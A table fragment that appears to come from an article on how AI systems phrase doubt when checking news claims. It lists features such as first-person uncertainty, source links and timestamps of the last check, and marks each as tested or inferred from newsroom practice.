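| "I can't tell" instead of "It is unclear" | Partly tested. First-person doubt worked better on medical questions, where the system also gave an answer. |
| Evidence alongside the doubt | Inferred from the headline experiment, where "unsure" raised belief in two false headlines. |
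| Links to sources | Tested, with mixed results. They may help people catch errors but can also create unearned trust. |
| A referral to people who are checking | Partly tested. Fact-checks written by people helped readers, but the experiment didn't test sending readers to them. |
| The main doubt in the first sentence | Inferred from newsroom practice and from failures such as Meta AI's late caveat. |
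| Separate findings on the video, caption and event | Inferred from how investigators verify footage. |
| A list of completed checks | Inferred from newsroom practice. |
| The time of the last check | Inferred from how newsrooms update breaking stories. |
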